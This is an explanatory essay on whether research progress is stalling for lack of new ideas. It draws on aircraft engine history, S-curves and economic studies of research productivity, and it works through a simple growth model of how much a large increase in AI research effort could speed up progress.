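# Can AI find new research directions, or will progress stall for lack of ideas?

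## What would it mean to run out of new ideas?

Science and technology advance when people find new ideas, such as a question nobody had asked or a method that can do more than the old ones. Some economists and scientists argue that such ideas are becoming scarce. Tyler Cowen made this argument about the American economy in *The Great Stagnation* (2011), and Nicholas Bloom and fellow economists measured how much more research each step of progress now takes. The science writer John Horgan argued in *The End of Science* that the greatest discoveries have already been made. AI systems have begun to solve research problems that experts had failed to solve. They might open new directions for research, or they might only finish, very quickly, the work that existing methods allow.

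To judge either claim, we need to know roughly what running out of new ideas looks like. The aircraft piston engine is one of the clearest examples.

### From the piston engine to the jet

A piston engine burns fuel inside cylinders to drive pistons, which turn a shaft and, in an aircraft, a propeller. Schaad's *Piston Engines and the First Fifty Years of Powered Flight* traces the engine from 1906, when Alberto Santos-Dumont flew in Paris on 50 horsepower, to 1956 and the Lockheed Starliner, an airliner with four engines of 3,450 horsepower each. Engineers achieved this increase largely by refinement, such as adding cylinders and fitting superchargers, compressors that force extra air into the engine so it can burn more fuel at heights where the air is thin. In one version of the Rolls-Royce Merlin, the engine of the Spitfire, the supercharger raised the output from 560 to 750 kilowatts,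 even though it consumed about 110 kilowatts itself.

For a while, aircraft speed rose with engine power. Between 1913 and 1939 the official record rose from 127 to 469 miles per hour, all of it with pistons and propellers. Progress with piston engines then nearly stopped. A rebuilt wartime fighter set the current official piston record of 532 miles per hour in 2017, a gain of 13 per cent in 78 years. A jet, the Gloster Meteor, had already flown at 606 miles per hour in November 1945, and another, the Lockheed SR-71, reached 2,193 in 1976.

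The physics of drag explains most of this. Air resistance grows roughly with the square of speed, and the power an aircraft needs is resistance multiplied by speed, so the power grows with the cube. Loftin (1985), in *Quest for Performance*, a NASA history of aircraft design, gives the relation the other way round:

maximum speed ∝ (power ÷ drag area)^(1/3)

An aircraft's drag area is the size of a flat plate that, held square to the wind, would meet about as much air resistance as the whole aircraft. To fly faster, designers could raise the power or shrink the drag area, and by 1945 they had nearly reached the limits of both. The P-51 Mustang reached 437 miles per hour on roughly 1,500 horsepower. Doubling that speed with the same airframe would have taken about 12,000. The most powerful piston aircraft engine ever built, the Lycoming XR-7755, had 36 cylinders and produced 5,000 horsepower,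 but it never entered service. Embry-Riddle's *Piston Engines* explains that designers could not keep adding cylinders because each extra row adds weight quickly and the rear rows overheat.

Drag had a similar history. A Fokker fighter of the First World War had a drag area of 12.6 square feet, and the Mustang, though much larger, had 3.6. By the formula, that reduction alone gives about 50 per cent more speed, but nobody could expect to repeat it, because an aircraft still needs wings and a body. The formula also overestimates speed near the speed of sound, where shock waves form and drag climbs steeply. Pilots of the P-38 Lightning lost control in steep dives for this reason, and some of the aircraft broke up. Propeller tips move through the air faster than the aircraft itself, so they have the same problem at lower flying speeds. At the end of the war, in Loftin's words, the propeller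 aircraft with a piston engine was "on a plateau with little expectation of major improvement".

The turbojet did away with the propeller. It compresses incoming air and burns fuel in it. The hot gas turns a turbine that runs the compressor, then shoots out through a nozzle.

### The S-curve

Engineers and economists often draw the life of a technology as an S-shaped curve, with performance on the vertical axis and time or effort along the bottom. Progress is slow while people learn how to make the thing work, fast in the middle, and slow again near the top. The simplest formula with this shape is the logistic equation:

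rate of change of P = k × P × (1 − P/L)

Here P is performance, k sets the pace of improvement, and L is the ceiling that the working principle imposes. When P is small, growth is almost exponential. When P reaches 90 per cent of L, the percentage growth rate has fallen to a tenth of its initial value. Real technologies follow the formula loosely if at all, but only L matters for the argument. More effort moves a technology along its curve faster but doesn't raise the ceiling.

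Progress over a century therefore needs a series of curves, each beginning before or soon after the last one flattens. Loftin describes the history of the aeroplane similarly, as a series of plateaus on which small refinements improve one type of aircraft without major changes to its concept. Some steps to a higher plateau combined existing technologies in one design, as the Douglas DC-3 airliner did. A few came from a new concept, such as the jet engine or the swept wing.

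It is less clear where one curve ends and another begins. *Resource reallocation across successive systemic innovations* (Cattani, 2024), a study of Rolls-Royce, divides the move from piston to jet engines into three innovations (turbojet, turboprop and turbofan), which splits the single new curve into several. The old and new engines also overlapped in design. Each of the Starliner's piston engines had three turbines in its exhaust, which recovered about 550 horsepower, and Schaad treats this hybrid as the link between the two eras.

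A more serious difficulty is that S-curves are easier to draw afterwards than to use for forecasting. In April 1939, nobody could have told from the chart that the new speed record for piston-engined aircraft would stand for thirty years. We also cannot tell from a flat stretch of data alone why it is flat.

### Three causes of stagnation

Jets eventually stopped getting faster too. Invention & Technology's *The Closing of the Aviation Frontier* dates the halt to the 1960s and puts the practical limits at about Mach 2.5 (two and a half times the speed of sound) for military aircraft and below Mach 1 for airliners. The plateau resembles that of the piston engine, but the causes were rather different. In 1956 two American aerodynamicists, Alfred Eggers and Clarence Syvertson, showed that an aircraft could use its own shock waves for extra lift, which let designers plan a bomber, the B-70, that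 would fly its whole mission at Mach 3. The White House cut it back to a prototype because missiles could do the same work. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, later refused to spend money that Congress had voted for a Mach 3 fighter. In March 1971 the House of Representatives rejected funds for a supersonic airliner by 215 votes to 204, after a campaign over noise, cost and pollution. There were technical obstacles too, since flight at such speeds heats the airframe beyond what aluminium can bear, but engineers had built aircraft that overcame them.

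So when progress stops, at least three explanations compete, and people often run them together.

Progress can stall for lack of resources, when researchers know what to try but don't have the money, staff or equipment to try it. The British engineer Frank Whittle obtained a patent on his jet engine in 1930 and was still looking for money in 1936, when he and two former pilots formed a company to raise it.

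Another is badly organised research, where the resources exist but go to the wrong work or the wrong people judge it. Whittle suffered from this as well. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Converging Paths of Whittle and von Ohain* recounts that Griffith, the scientist whose opinion counted against him, favoured piston engines and had a proprietary interest in the subject. Success with an old method can have a similar effect without any conflict of interest. Boeing, the leading builder of heavy bombers, distrusted the shock-wave principle and lost the B-70 contract to a rival that used it. In the computer disk-drive industry, *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S‐Curve. Part II* (1992) found that newcomers had an advantage over established firms when an innovation changed how the components fitted together, but not when it improved the components.

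The last explanation is that few ideas are left to find. Gains shrink despite adequate money and organisation because people have already made the available improvements. The piston engine in 1945 fits this explanation best, since warring governments had funded it lavishly and the best engineers of several countries had worked on it.

Distinguishing between a lack of resources, bad organisation and an exhausted principle matters because they need different remedies. A larger budget fixes a lack of resources. Better judges and incentives fix bad organisation at little extra cost. Neither remedy helps much when a principle is exhausted, and doubling the budget then brings only a small improvement. In practice, the symptoms overlap. When ideas become harder to find, each one takes more people, and researchers experience this as a shortage of money. When institutions reject good proposals, the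 remaining ideas look weak, and an observer may conclude that there is nothing left to discover.

When we say a field is out of ideas, we should also specify whether we mean ideas for one method or for any method. In 1945, engineers had few ideas left for improving the piston engine, but they still had other ideas for propelling aircraft. The claim that every possible method is near its limit is much stronger, and examples like the piston engine can't establish it, because jet engines went on to replace it in most large aircraft.

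### Five kinds of novelty

Whether AI can relieve a shortage of ideas depends on which kinds of ideas are scarce. Ideas can be new in very different ways, and a system might be excellent at producing some kinds and useless at others. This section distinguishes five kinds.

- A better answer by a known method. The Mustang owed its low drag, according to Loftin, largely to careful detailed design and to refinement that continued throughout its production. Work that improves results without changing the basic principle is optimisation.
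- A known method carried to a problem where nobody had used it. The piston engine was a nineteenth-century machine when the French engineer Léon Levavasseur patented an eight-cylinder version for aeroplanes in 1902. He aimed at 80 horsepower from 100 kilograms, and his first engine gave 24, so the transfer took some work.
- A new method. Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany independently turned the turbojet into a practical engine in the late 1930s.
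- A new question. Builders of steam engines had long asked how to improve the engines they had. In 1824 Sadi Carnot asked how much work heat could yield in any engine whatever, and the science of thermodynamics grew out of his answer.
- A new framework, meaning a new set of basic assumptions and concepts within which a field states its problems. Many eighteenth-century chemists held that a burning substance gives off a component called phlogiston. Antoine Lavoisier proposed that it takes something up from the air, which he named oxygen, and chemists then had to restate much of what they knew.

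A new direction is a question, method or framework that leads to work nobody was doing. Optimisation does not create one, but applying a known method to a new problem sometimes does, as it did for powered flight. Sometimes it yields only a single good result.

This sorting into five kinds is rough. Turbines existed before the turbojet, so one could describe Whittle's engine as a known machine put to a new use, or as recombination, the joining of existing ideas into a new one. The choice depends largely on how much of the older practice had to be abandoned. The five kinds are also not ranked by value, since a refined fighter in 1944 was worth more to its pilots than an unproven new concept.

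The notion of a framework comes mostly from Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, who called it a paradigm. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he argued that scientists spend most of their time on what he called normal science. They accept a framework, learn from it which problems deserve attention and what a solution should look like, and solve puzzles within it. Some results don't fit the framework. Metals, for instance, gain weight when they burn, but phlogiston theory held that burning things lose a substance called phlogiston. Scientists usually set such anomalies aside or patch the theory (a few chemists gave phlogiston negative weight). If the anomalies pile up and a rival framework handles them better, the field may adopt it, which Kuhn called a scientific revolution. He saw value in normal science because he thought its narrow, detailed work exposes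 the anomalies in the first place. The economist Giovanni Dosi later applied the scheme to technology, where a paradigm consists of a model of the device and the particular problems that come with it. The engineers who added cylinders to piston engines were doing excellent normal engineering in this sense, but their work did not bring them any closer to the jet engine.

### Language models and automatic tests

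Most of the AI systems in this dispute are built around a language model, a program that predicts text. It contains adjustable values, often many billions of them. During training, a computer runs the program on a vast amount of human writing and adjusts the values so that it predicts the next word, or fragment of a word, more accurately. To produce text, the program picks a likely fragment, adds it to the text so far and predicts again. Further training makes it useful for answering questions and working through long problems.

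Sceptics suspect that a program trained on human writing can only rearrange what people already know. On its own this is a weak argument, because human researchers also learn from what others wrote, and a likely next step from known premises can be one that nobody has taken.

A research agent is a language model with tools and instructions that let it do research with little human help. It can search for papers, propose an idea, write and run code for an experiment, read the results, decide what to try next and write everything up.

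Developers can also train a model on more than existing text. They give it a problem, let it make many attempts and test each one automatically. Training then makes the kinds of attempt that passed more likely. The test result is a checkable reward. For example, the test might check whether a program runs correctly or whether a computer can verify a proof. The model can therefore find a solution that no person ever wrote down, but this training is limited to problems for which somebody has a test.

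Mathematics has an unusually good test of whether a proof is correct. Mathematicians usually write proofs for one another, leaving out steps they expect a colleague to fill in, and they occasionally miss an error. A formal proof spells out every step in a language such as Lean, so a computer can check all of it. If the check succeeds, the conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions as written. The check cannot show whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant, or whether the theorem was worth proving.

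That last limitation applies well beyond mathematics. A better answer found by a known method can usually be scored on something like speed or error rate. A new question or framework often has no score at first, and it may do badly on existing ones. In 1923 Edgar Buckingham of the US National Bureau of Standards compared jets with propellers at the low altitudes and speeds of the day and saw no prospect that the kind of jet propulsion he considered would ever be of practical value. An automatic test based on the same comparison would have steered a search away from the jet, even if every score had been correct. Researchers use the word "taste" for the skill of judging which questions are worth pursuing before the answer is known, and a checkable reward for that skill is much harder to define.

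There are thus two questions. The first is whether progress is short of ideas or short of resources and good organisation. The second is whether, where ideas are lacking, AI can supply the kinds that are needed.

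## Has progress slowed because ideas are harder to find?

In *The Great Stagnation*, Cowen argued that the United States had grown for generations by picking "low-hanging fruit": free land, clever children who had had little schooling, and technologies such as electricity and the car, which changed one industry after another. He argued that most of this fruit had gone by the 1970s, when the typical family's income began to grow more slowly. Of the three, only the technologies are ideas. A country can settle its empty land and extend secondary schooling to most of its children only once, so income growth could have slowed even if inventors had kept up their old pace.

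Cowen did not think the slowdown would last. The subtitle of his book says that America "will (eventually) feel better". *Draft for comment*, an essay posted on the Progress Forum, contrasts him with the economist Robert Gordon, who predicted "the death of innovation, the end of growth".

We can't tell whether an economy has slowed for lack of ideas or for some other reason unless we know how much research each step of progress takes.

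### What a percentage point of growth costs

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from an equation that many models of long-run growth share:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

The equation is true by definition, because research productivity is defined as growth divided by the number of researchers. To count researchers, the economists divided research spending by the wage of skilled workers, so that a pay rise isn't counted as extra researchers. If a fixed number of researchers could keep a technology improving by the same percentage every year, research productivity would be constant. They found that research productivity was falling almost everywhere they looked.

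The best-known example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is computer chips. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows by roughly 35 per cent a year, and the industry kept this up for decades. Sustaining that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so research productivity has fallen to less than an eighteenth of its earlier level, a decline of about 7 per cent a year.

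Farming has a similar record. Between 1969 and 2009 the yields of major American crops grew by about 1.5 per cent a year, while research on them expanded between sixfold and 24-fold, depending on the crop. Those are the economists' figures, as reported in *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an Asterisk magazine article that disputes their conclusion. In medicine, Bloom and his co-authors compared the years of life saved from cancer with the number of published clinical trials. The ratio rose until the mid-1980s, then fell from more than eight years of life per trial, for every 100,000 people, to just over one by 2006.

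These cases each follow a single technology or disease, where the S-curve leads us to expect research productivity to fall. Research productivity in piston engines, measured in 1945, would have been collapsing just as the jet engine arrived. Figures for whole firms and the whole economy are better evidence, because a firm can move its researchers from an old technology to a new one. Among publicly traded American firms, research productivity fell by 8 to 10 per cent a year. For the American economy it fell by about 5 per cent a year, which halves it roughly every fourteen years. Research effort has grown about twentyfold since the 1930s, yet productivity growth is slower now than it was then. New technologies kept arriving, but not fast enough to make up for the growing effort needed to improve the old ones.

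Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, an early comment on the paper, questioned why steady percentage growth should be the benchmark. The choice matters a great deal. Another 50 horsepower would have doubled the power of Santos-Dumont's 1906 engine but added less than 1.5 per cent to one of the Starliner's engines. By the equation above, an engineer who contributed as much horsepower per year in 1956 as in 1906 would have become almost seventy times less productive. The difference is even larger for chips. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies density about three million times, so the number of transistors each researcher adds to a chip has increased more than a hundred-thousandfold.

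The objection changes what "harder" means, but the finding still matters. People measure growth in living standards in percentages, so it is important to know whether the present number of researchers can sustain 2 per cent growth. The evidence from Bloom and colleagues suggests they can't, but the equation doesn't explain why. Research productivity is the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, so anything that slows growth without reducing the number of researchers will lower it, even if it has nothing to do with ideas.

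### The dispute over disruptive papers

Citations offer evidence that doesn't depend on sales or harvests. In 2023 the sociologists Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk published an analysis of about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They used the CD index, which measures whether a work displaces the earlier work it builds on ("disrupts") or reinforces it ("consolidates"). The reasoning is that later authors will cite a paper but stop citing its sources if it makes them obsolete, and will tend to cite both if it only adds to them.

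The index counts the papers published in the years after the one under study, usually five, and sorts them into three groups. N_F is the number that cite the paper but none of its references. N_B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references. N_R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper. Then:

CD = (N_F − N_B) ÷ (N_F + N_B + N_R)

Suppose that in the five years after a paper is published, six papers cite it but none of its references, two cite both it and one of its references, and two cite one of its references but not the paper itself. The index is (6 − 2) ÷ 10, or 0.4. It ranges from 1, when all the later papers cite only the new paper, to −1, when they all cite both the paper and its references.

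Park, Leahey and Funk reported that the average disruption score of social science papers fell from 0.52 in 1945 to 0.04 in 2010, with similar declines in other fields and in patents. The number of highly disruptive works stayed roughly constant while the total number of works grew enormously. This looks much like the pattern in chips, where more effort produced the same yield.

The most damaging criticism concerns missing data. In the example above, suppose the database has lost the paper's list of references. No later paper then appears to cite any of those references. The eight that cite the paper all count towards N_F, the other two drop out, and the index is 8 ÷ 8, or 1, so the missing data gives an ordinary paper the highest possible score for disruptiveness. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*,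 found nearly a million papers with a score of exactly 1 in the original data. Faulty plotting software had left these papers out of the charts of the score distribution, but they were still included in the averages.

Records with missing references are more common among older works, and that alone can make disruption appear to decline. Suppose the true average index is 0.02 every year. If a fifth of the records from an early year have lost their references, the measured average is about 0.22. If only 3 per cent have lost them in a later year, it is about 0.05. Measured disruption then falls by about three-quarters solely because the records are more complete.

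When Holst and colleagues removed the papers and patents with a score of 1, the decline almost completely disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents. When they shuffled the citations at random, keeping each work's date and its numbers of references and citations, the scores declined in nearly the same way as in the real data. They also looked up the original documents for a sample of 100 papers and 100 patents that supposedly cited nothing, and found that 93 per cent of the papers and 98 per cent of the patents did have references.

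Park, Leahey and Funk replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) that disruptiveness still declines after controlling for works with no recorded references. Their regression estimates how much the average paper's disruptiveness score in each year differs from the average at the start of the series. For most of the late 1940s and early 1950s, the difference is too small to distinguish from zero. By 1969 it is −0.0128 and statistically significant. In the same regression, papers with no recorded references score 0.69 higher.

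With millions of papers, a regression can detect a very small change, and a change of about 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1 is very small compared with the fall first reported. Longer reference lists could also explain some of that change, since a later paper is more likely to cite at least one of thirty references than one of three. For patents, a decline is still visible after the correction, but for papers, the index gives little support to the idea that science has become dramatically less disruptive.

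### Large fields and familiar words

In a 2021 study of 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers, Johan Chu and James Evans found that the most-cited papers take a larger share of citations in larger fields and stay at the top for longer. In electrical engineering, the top 1 per cent of papers received 8.6 per cent of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7 per cent when it published 100,000. Chu and Evans suggest that researchers who face more papers than they can read fall back on well-known ones, so even a good new idea has trouble getting noticed.

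If that is right, the ideas exist but the field overlooks them because it is poorly organised. The figures also fit another explanation. Large fields are often mature, and a mature field may keep citing the same papers because they were correct and nobody has found anything better. Telling the two explanations apart would require finding good papers that a crowded field neglected and a smaller field would have taken up.

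In a 2015 study of about 20 million articles in physics, astronomy and biomedicine, the information scientist Staša Milojević measured the range of research topics without using citations. She counted the different phrases in the titles of a fixed number of articles, so that a year wouldn't score higher just because more articles were published. A wide vocabulary suggests that researchers are working on many different topics. She found that the vocabulary didn't always widen in the same periods that output grew, and that papers by large teams covered a narrower range of topics than the same number of papers by small teams.

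However, titles are weak evidence about ideas. A field can narrow its vocabulary by agreeing on standard terms, which usually helps it, and researchers can give an old method a new name. The study does show that counting publications is a poor way to measure new directions. It doesn't show whether those directions were hard to find or whether researchers had good reasons, such as a grant or a career, to stay with their existing topics.

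### Longer training and weaker recruits

Bloom and colleagues' title suggests that undiscovered ideas have become scarcer. Two other explanations attribute the slowdown to researchers instead. Under either one, research productivity across the economy could fall even if there were as many good ideas left to find as ever.

The economist Benjamin Jones calls his explanation the burden of knowledge. Newcomers must learn what is already known in a field before they can add to it, and each generation leaves more to learn. People can respond by studying for longer, or by specializing more narrowly and working in teams with specialists in neighbouring areas. Longer study shortens the creative part of a career, and teams have to spend time coordinating. Narrower expertise also makes it less likely that one person will know enough about two distant fields to connect them.

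Jones (2009) found that, as one would expect, inventors are older at their first invention and work in larger teams as knowledge grows. These trends could have other causes, though. Expensive equipment also requires large teams, and employers may demand longer degrees than the work needs. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, also point out that Jones connects age and team size to economic growth through a model rather than directly in the data.

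The burden can also shrink when a new framework makes old knowledge unnecessary. Chemistry students today don't learn the patches that kept phlogiston theory going, and jet engineers don't need to know how to cool the rear cylinders of a 36-cylinder piston engine. So the burden should be heaviest in fields that keep building on one framework for a long time.

Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu (2024) offer the other explanation, that the average ability of researchers falls as research expands. When few people do research, they are mostly the ones most gifted at it, and the people recruited later are somewhat less suited to it. Suppose that ten researchers make one discovery a year each, and that the next ten make half a discovery each. Doubling the staff then raises the total only from ten to fifteen, and average productivity falls by a quarter, although the original ten find as much as before.

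Ekerdt and Wu attribute 37 to 53 per cent of the decline in research productivity to this effect, which leaves about half unexplained. Fort and colleagues note that the effect is temporary. It lasts only while the share of the workforce in research is growing. If it explains much of the past decline, research productivity may fall less in future than the past trend implies.

### More patents, but not more growth

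Fort and colleagues dispute that each idea now takes more research. They separate how research produces ideas from how ideas produce growth, two steps that the equation combines. They linked American patents to census records of private firms from 1977 to 2021 and used patents to measure ideas.

Over the period, real spending on research and development (R&D) about tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat, the same divergence that Bloom and colleagues describe. But patents per dollar of R&D rose to roughly one and a half times their initial level. Earlier studies had found a decline, and Fort and colleagues also find one when they look only at publicly traded firms. Those firms' share of American patents fell from 63 per cent at the start of the period to 55 per cent at the end.

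A rise in patents would mean little if the patents had become trivial, so the researchers also count "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from that of earlier patents and resembles that of later ones. Breakthroughs per dollar surged with personal computers and the internet, then fell back but finished above their starting point. (The threefold rise reported in Asterisk comes from a 2025 draft.) The researchers also look at how patenting changes within a firm when it spends more on R&D. In the late 1970s, a 10 per cent increase in R&D was associated with about 2.5 per cent more patents, and by the 2010s with about 4.6 per cent more.

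Much of the apparent conflict between this result and that of Bloom and colleagues comes from measuring different things. Imagine ten researchers and a stock of 100 ideas. Each researcher finds one idea a year, so the stock grows by 10 per cent. Much later the stock is 1,000, and ten researchers find one and a half ideas each, so it grows by 1.5 per cent. Ideas per researcher have risen by half, which is the kind of result that Fort and colleagues report. Research productivity as Bloom and colleagues measure it, growth per researcher, has fallen by 85 per cent. Ideas have not become harder to find, but growth at the old rate would take nearly seven times as many researchers. Fort and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They find that more R&D brings more patents, but not that it makes the stock of patents grow faster.

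The example assumes that a new idea adds less when there are already many others. Suppose each patent instead raised productivity by a fixed percentage, however many already existed. Spending tripled and each unit of spending produced one and a half times as many patents, which makes more than four times as many patents in total, so growth should have accelerated. It didn't, so either the average patent contributes less than it used to or something else has held growth down.

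Fort and colleagues think the other force matters more. They find that firms whose stock of patents grows faster also have faster growth in sales per worker, and that this link has strengthened. Ten extra percentage points of patent growth went with 1.2 extra points of growth in sales per worker in the first five years of the data, and 3.7 in the last five. After the early 2000s, the drag on growth came from factors common to all the firms. One possible factor is that firms now benefit less from one another's ideas.

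A firm can also grow by taking business from a rival, which adds little to the economy. There is some evidence for this in manufacturing. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) found that the returns to research there rose sharply between 1976 and 2018. It also found that technological rivalry had intensified and concluded that the results of research must lose their value sooner. A firm that makes its competitor's product obsolete earns a high return, but part of that return comes at the competitor's expense.

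Economists disagree even about manufacturing alone. Lashkari and Pearce (2026), at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, attribute the slowdown in American manufacturing to falling research productivity, since firms and industries had increased their R&D spending. Fort and colleagues would answer that manufacturing is the wrong place to look, because its share of breakthrough patents fell from 73 to 12 per cent. But that doesn't explain why Ando, Bessen and Wang, who also studied manufacturing, reached the opposite conclusion.

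An Asterisk article draws on Fort and colleagues' work to argue that researchers still produce good ideas at the old rate, but markets have become worse at turning them into growth. An economy's productivity is an average weighted by the size of each firm, so it depends on whether the better firms expand. If two firms of equal size produce 100 and 60 units per worker, their average is 80. If both improve by 10 per cent, to 110 and 66, and keep their shares of the workforce, the average rises to 88. If the better firm shrinks to a third of the workforce, the same improvements bring the average to just under 81. The article cites work by Ryan Decker and colleagues, who found that American firms kept improving at their earlier pace while less productive ones gained market share. It also cites Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates, who blame most of the loss of competition on lagging firms that no longer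 catch up with the leaders.

Poor markets can't explain the whole record, though they may well have slowed growth in recent decades. Akcigit and Ates describe a change since about 1980, whereas Bloom and colleagues find research productivity falling from the 1930s onwards. Poor markets also don't explain the trend in chips. As Asterisk suggests, crop yields can stagnate even when research succeeds, because farmers may not buy the better seed. But chip makers put each doubling into production, and the number of researchers needed for a doubling still rose 18-fold.

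Patents also capture only some kinds of ideas, mostly better answers, known methods put to new uses, and new methods. Carnot could not have patented the question of how much work heat can yield, and Lavoisier could not have patented oxygen. Fort and colleagues concede that ideas outside the patent system might matter more for growth and might be getting scarcer. If new questions and frameworks had stopped appearing, patent counts could stay high for a long time while engineers worked through the consequences of the old ones.

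The surge in breakthroughs fits this possibility, but it also fits more hopeful ones. Fort and colleagues read the episode as a burst of ideas that followed the opening of a new field and faded as the field matured. They also cite a 2025 study of the drug industry, where chemists discover new functional groups of atoms less often than before but compensate by combining known groups in new drugs. Returns seem to shrink within a field and recover when a new one opens, as they did in the S-curves of aircraft history. We can't tell from the economic data whether new fields will keep opening.

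### Is the feeling of exhaustion an illusion?

The psychologist Adam Mastroianni, who writes the newsletter *Experimental History*, thinks that people are bound to feel they are running out of ideas whether or not they are. A discovery seems easy once somebody has made it, and we forget how long intelligent people lived without it. We can't see the ideas nobody has had yet, so they never seem easy. We therefore conclude that our predecessors had easier discoveries to make.

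The jet engine supports his point. It seems an obvious step now, but Buckingham did the calculations in 1923 and saw no future in the jet propulsion he examined. Ideas that look easy to find today were not obvious to most people at the time.

This is a good reason to distrust the impressions of scientists who say their field is finished, but it doesn't show that ideas are plentiful, because the illusion would be just as strong if they were scarce. Hindsight may distort our view of what chip engineers achieved in 1971, but it doesn't change how many of them the industry employed. If Mastroianni is right, something else must explain the falling productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured, such as poor organisation or a growing burden of knowledge.

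### What AI could repair

These explanations make different predictions about how much AI would help.

The burden of knowledge gives the most straightforward case for optimism. A language model is trained on more of the written record than any person could read, and it doesn't have to be trained again for each new project. It can work on a problem that spans chemistry and statistics without needing a chemist and a statistician to collaborate. If progress is slow mainly because people need thirty years to reach the edge of one narrow field, such a system removes much of the obstacle. It would help less if people learn the important knowledge at the laboratory bench and never write it down.

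Ekerdt and Wu's explanation is encouraging for a different reason. Human research expands by recruiting people with less aptitude for it, but adding copies of an AI system doesn't lower average ability, because every copy is equally able. The copies may still duplicate one another's work, since identical systems are likely to have similar ideas.

If new ideas take more effort to find once the easy ones are gone, cheap AI researchers can supply that effort. How much the economy would grow as a result depends on how steeply the required effort rises, which is a question for growth models. It also depends on what the researchers work on, since even a million AI engineers could not have improved the piston engine beyond its limits.

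In crowded fields, an AI system that reads every paper might find good work that human readers missed. But the same system can also write papers, and if Chu and Evans are right, a large increase in papers would make the famous ones more dominant. We can measure whether researchers who use AI explore more widely or more narrowly.

Asterisk's explanation offers the least hope, because if inventions already outrun the economy's ability to use them, an AI that produces more will mostly add to the unused ones. The Economic Innovation Group, a policy institute where Goldschlag works, says "a country of more and more geniuses" is the right remedy if ideas are the constraint, but asks what follows if they are not. AI might still help a small firm copy a large one's methods, or a farmer choose a better seed, but it would not by itself stop a dominant company from shutting out competitors.

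## Would a vast number of AI researchers be enough?

The number of researchers has always depended on how many people a society could educate. AI might remove that limit. In October 2026 the economist Noah Smith argued on his blog, Noahpinion, that once an AI agent can do research on its own, the world can have as many researchers as it has chips and data centres to run them. He thinks AI removes the burden of knowledge too, since it can take in a field's whole literature very quickly. He also expects discoveries to raise national income, part of which will pay for more AI researchers.

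He doesn't claim that this can go on forever. AI might eventually run into diminishing returns, and people might still have to supply the long-term conceptual thinking, where he sees signs that AI has progressed more slowly. He would bet against that lasting much longer but admits it might.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, predicted in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. He imagined "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of a model more capable than a Nobel prizewinner, each working ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. So even Amodei expected an enormous increase in research effort to make progress only about ten times faster.

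Holden Karnofsky, in *Why it matters if "ideas get harder to find"*, thinks ideas naturally get harder to find, so we should expect stagnation unless the number of people looking for them grows fast enough. One way to increase it is to give more people a decent chance of becoming innovators, for example by lowering barriers in poor countries. Once everyone has that chance, either the population has to grow or something like advanced AI has to do the work. Better culture and institutions would help too, but he expects less from them. The population may not keep growing, however. For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* quotes an abstract by the economist Charles Jones, who points out that fertility in rich countries is already below replacement. In standard growth models, a shrinking population leads to stagnating living standards.

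Karnofsky compares innovation to mining. An innovator speeds up a discovery that somebody else would have made later, as Whittle and von Ohain's independent work on the turbojet suggests. If he is right, a large increase in research capacity should produce a lot of ideas, though how many depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

### What a thousandfold increase would buy

Bloom and colleagues set growth equal to research productivity multiplied by the number of researchers. To let ideas get harder to find, economists make research productivity fall as technology improves:

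g = a × S ÷ A^b

Here g is the growth rate of technology, A is its level and S is the research effort. The constant a only sets the scale. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Research productivity never falls if b is 0, and drops to an eighth with each doubling of technology if b is 3. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) builds on a version of this equation from a 1995 paper by Charles Jones.

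Technology (A) grows at a constant rate only if research effort (S) rises at the same rate as A^b. When A grows at rate g, A^b grows at about b × g, so research effort has to grow about b times as fast as technology. With b = 3, keeping technology growing at 2 per cent a year takes about 6 per cent more research effort every year.

Bloom and colleagues' figures give rough values for b, because research productivity should fall each year by b times the growth rate of technology. In the American economy, research productivity fell by about 5 per cent a year while technology grew by somewhat under 2 per cent, so b is about 3. In chips, it fell by 7 per cent a year while density grew by 35 per cent, so b is about 0.2. For the same proportional improvement, ideas have become harder to find, but much less so in chips than in the economy as a whole.

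Now suppose that b is 3, technology stands at 1 and growth is 2 per cent a year. Overnight, AI multiplies research effort by a thousand, and it then stays at that level. The result is easiest to calculate using the cube of A. If A grows at aS ÷ A³, then A³ grows at three times that rate, and its yearly gain is 3aS, which doesn't depend on A. Before the jump, aS was 0.02. After it, aS is 20, so A³ rises by 60 every year:

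A³ = 1 + 60t

where t is the number of years since the jump.

| Years since the jump | Technology | Growth rate per year | Technology at a steady 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 33% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 6.7 | 6.6% | 1.1 |
| 10 | 8.4 | 3.3% | 1.2 |
| 17 | 10.1 | 2.0% | 1.4 |
| 50 | 14.4 | 0.7% | 2.7 |
| 100 | 18.2 | 0.3% | 7.4 |

Technology reaches ten times its starting level when A³ is 1,000, which takes 999 ÷ 60, or about 17 years, compared with about 115 years at a steady 2 per cent growth. But by then research productivity has fallen to a thousandth of its earlier level, which cancels the thousandfold increase in effort, so growth is back at 2 per cent and still falling. The next tenfold rise would take more than 16,000 years.

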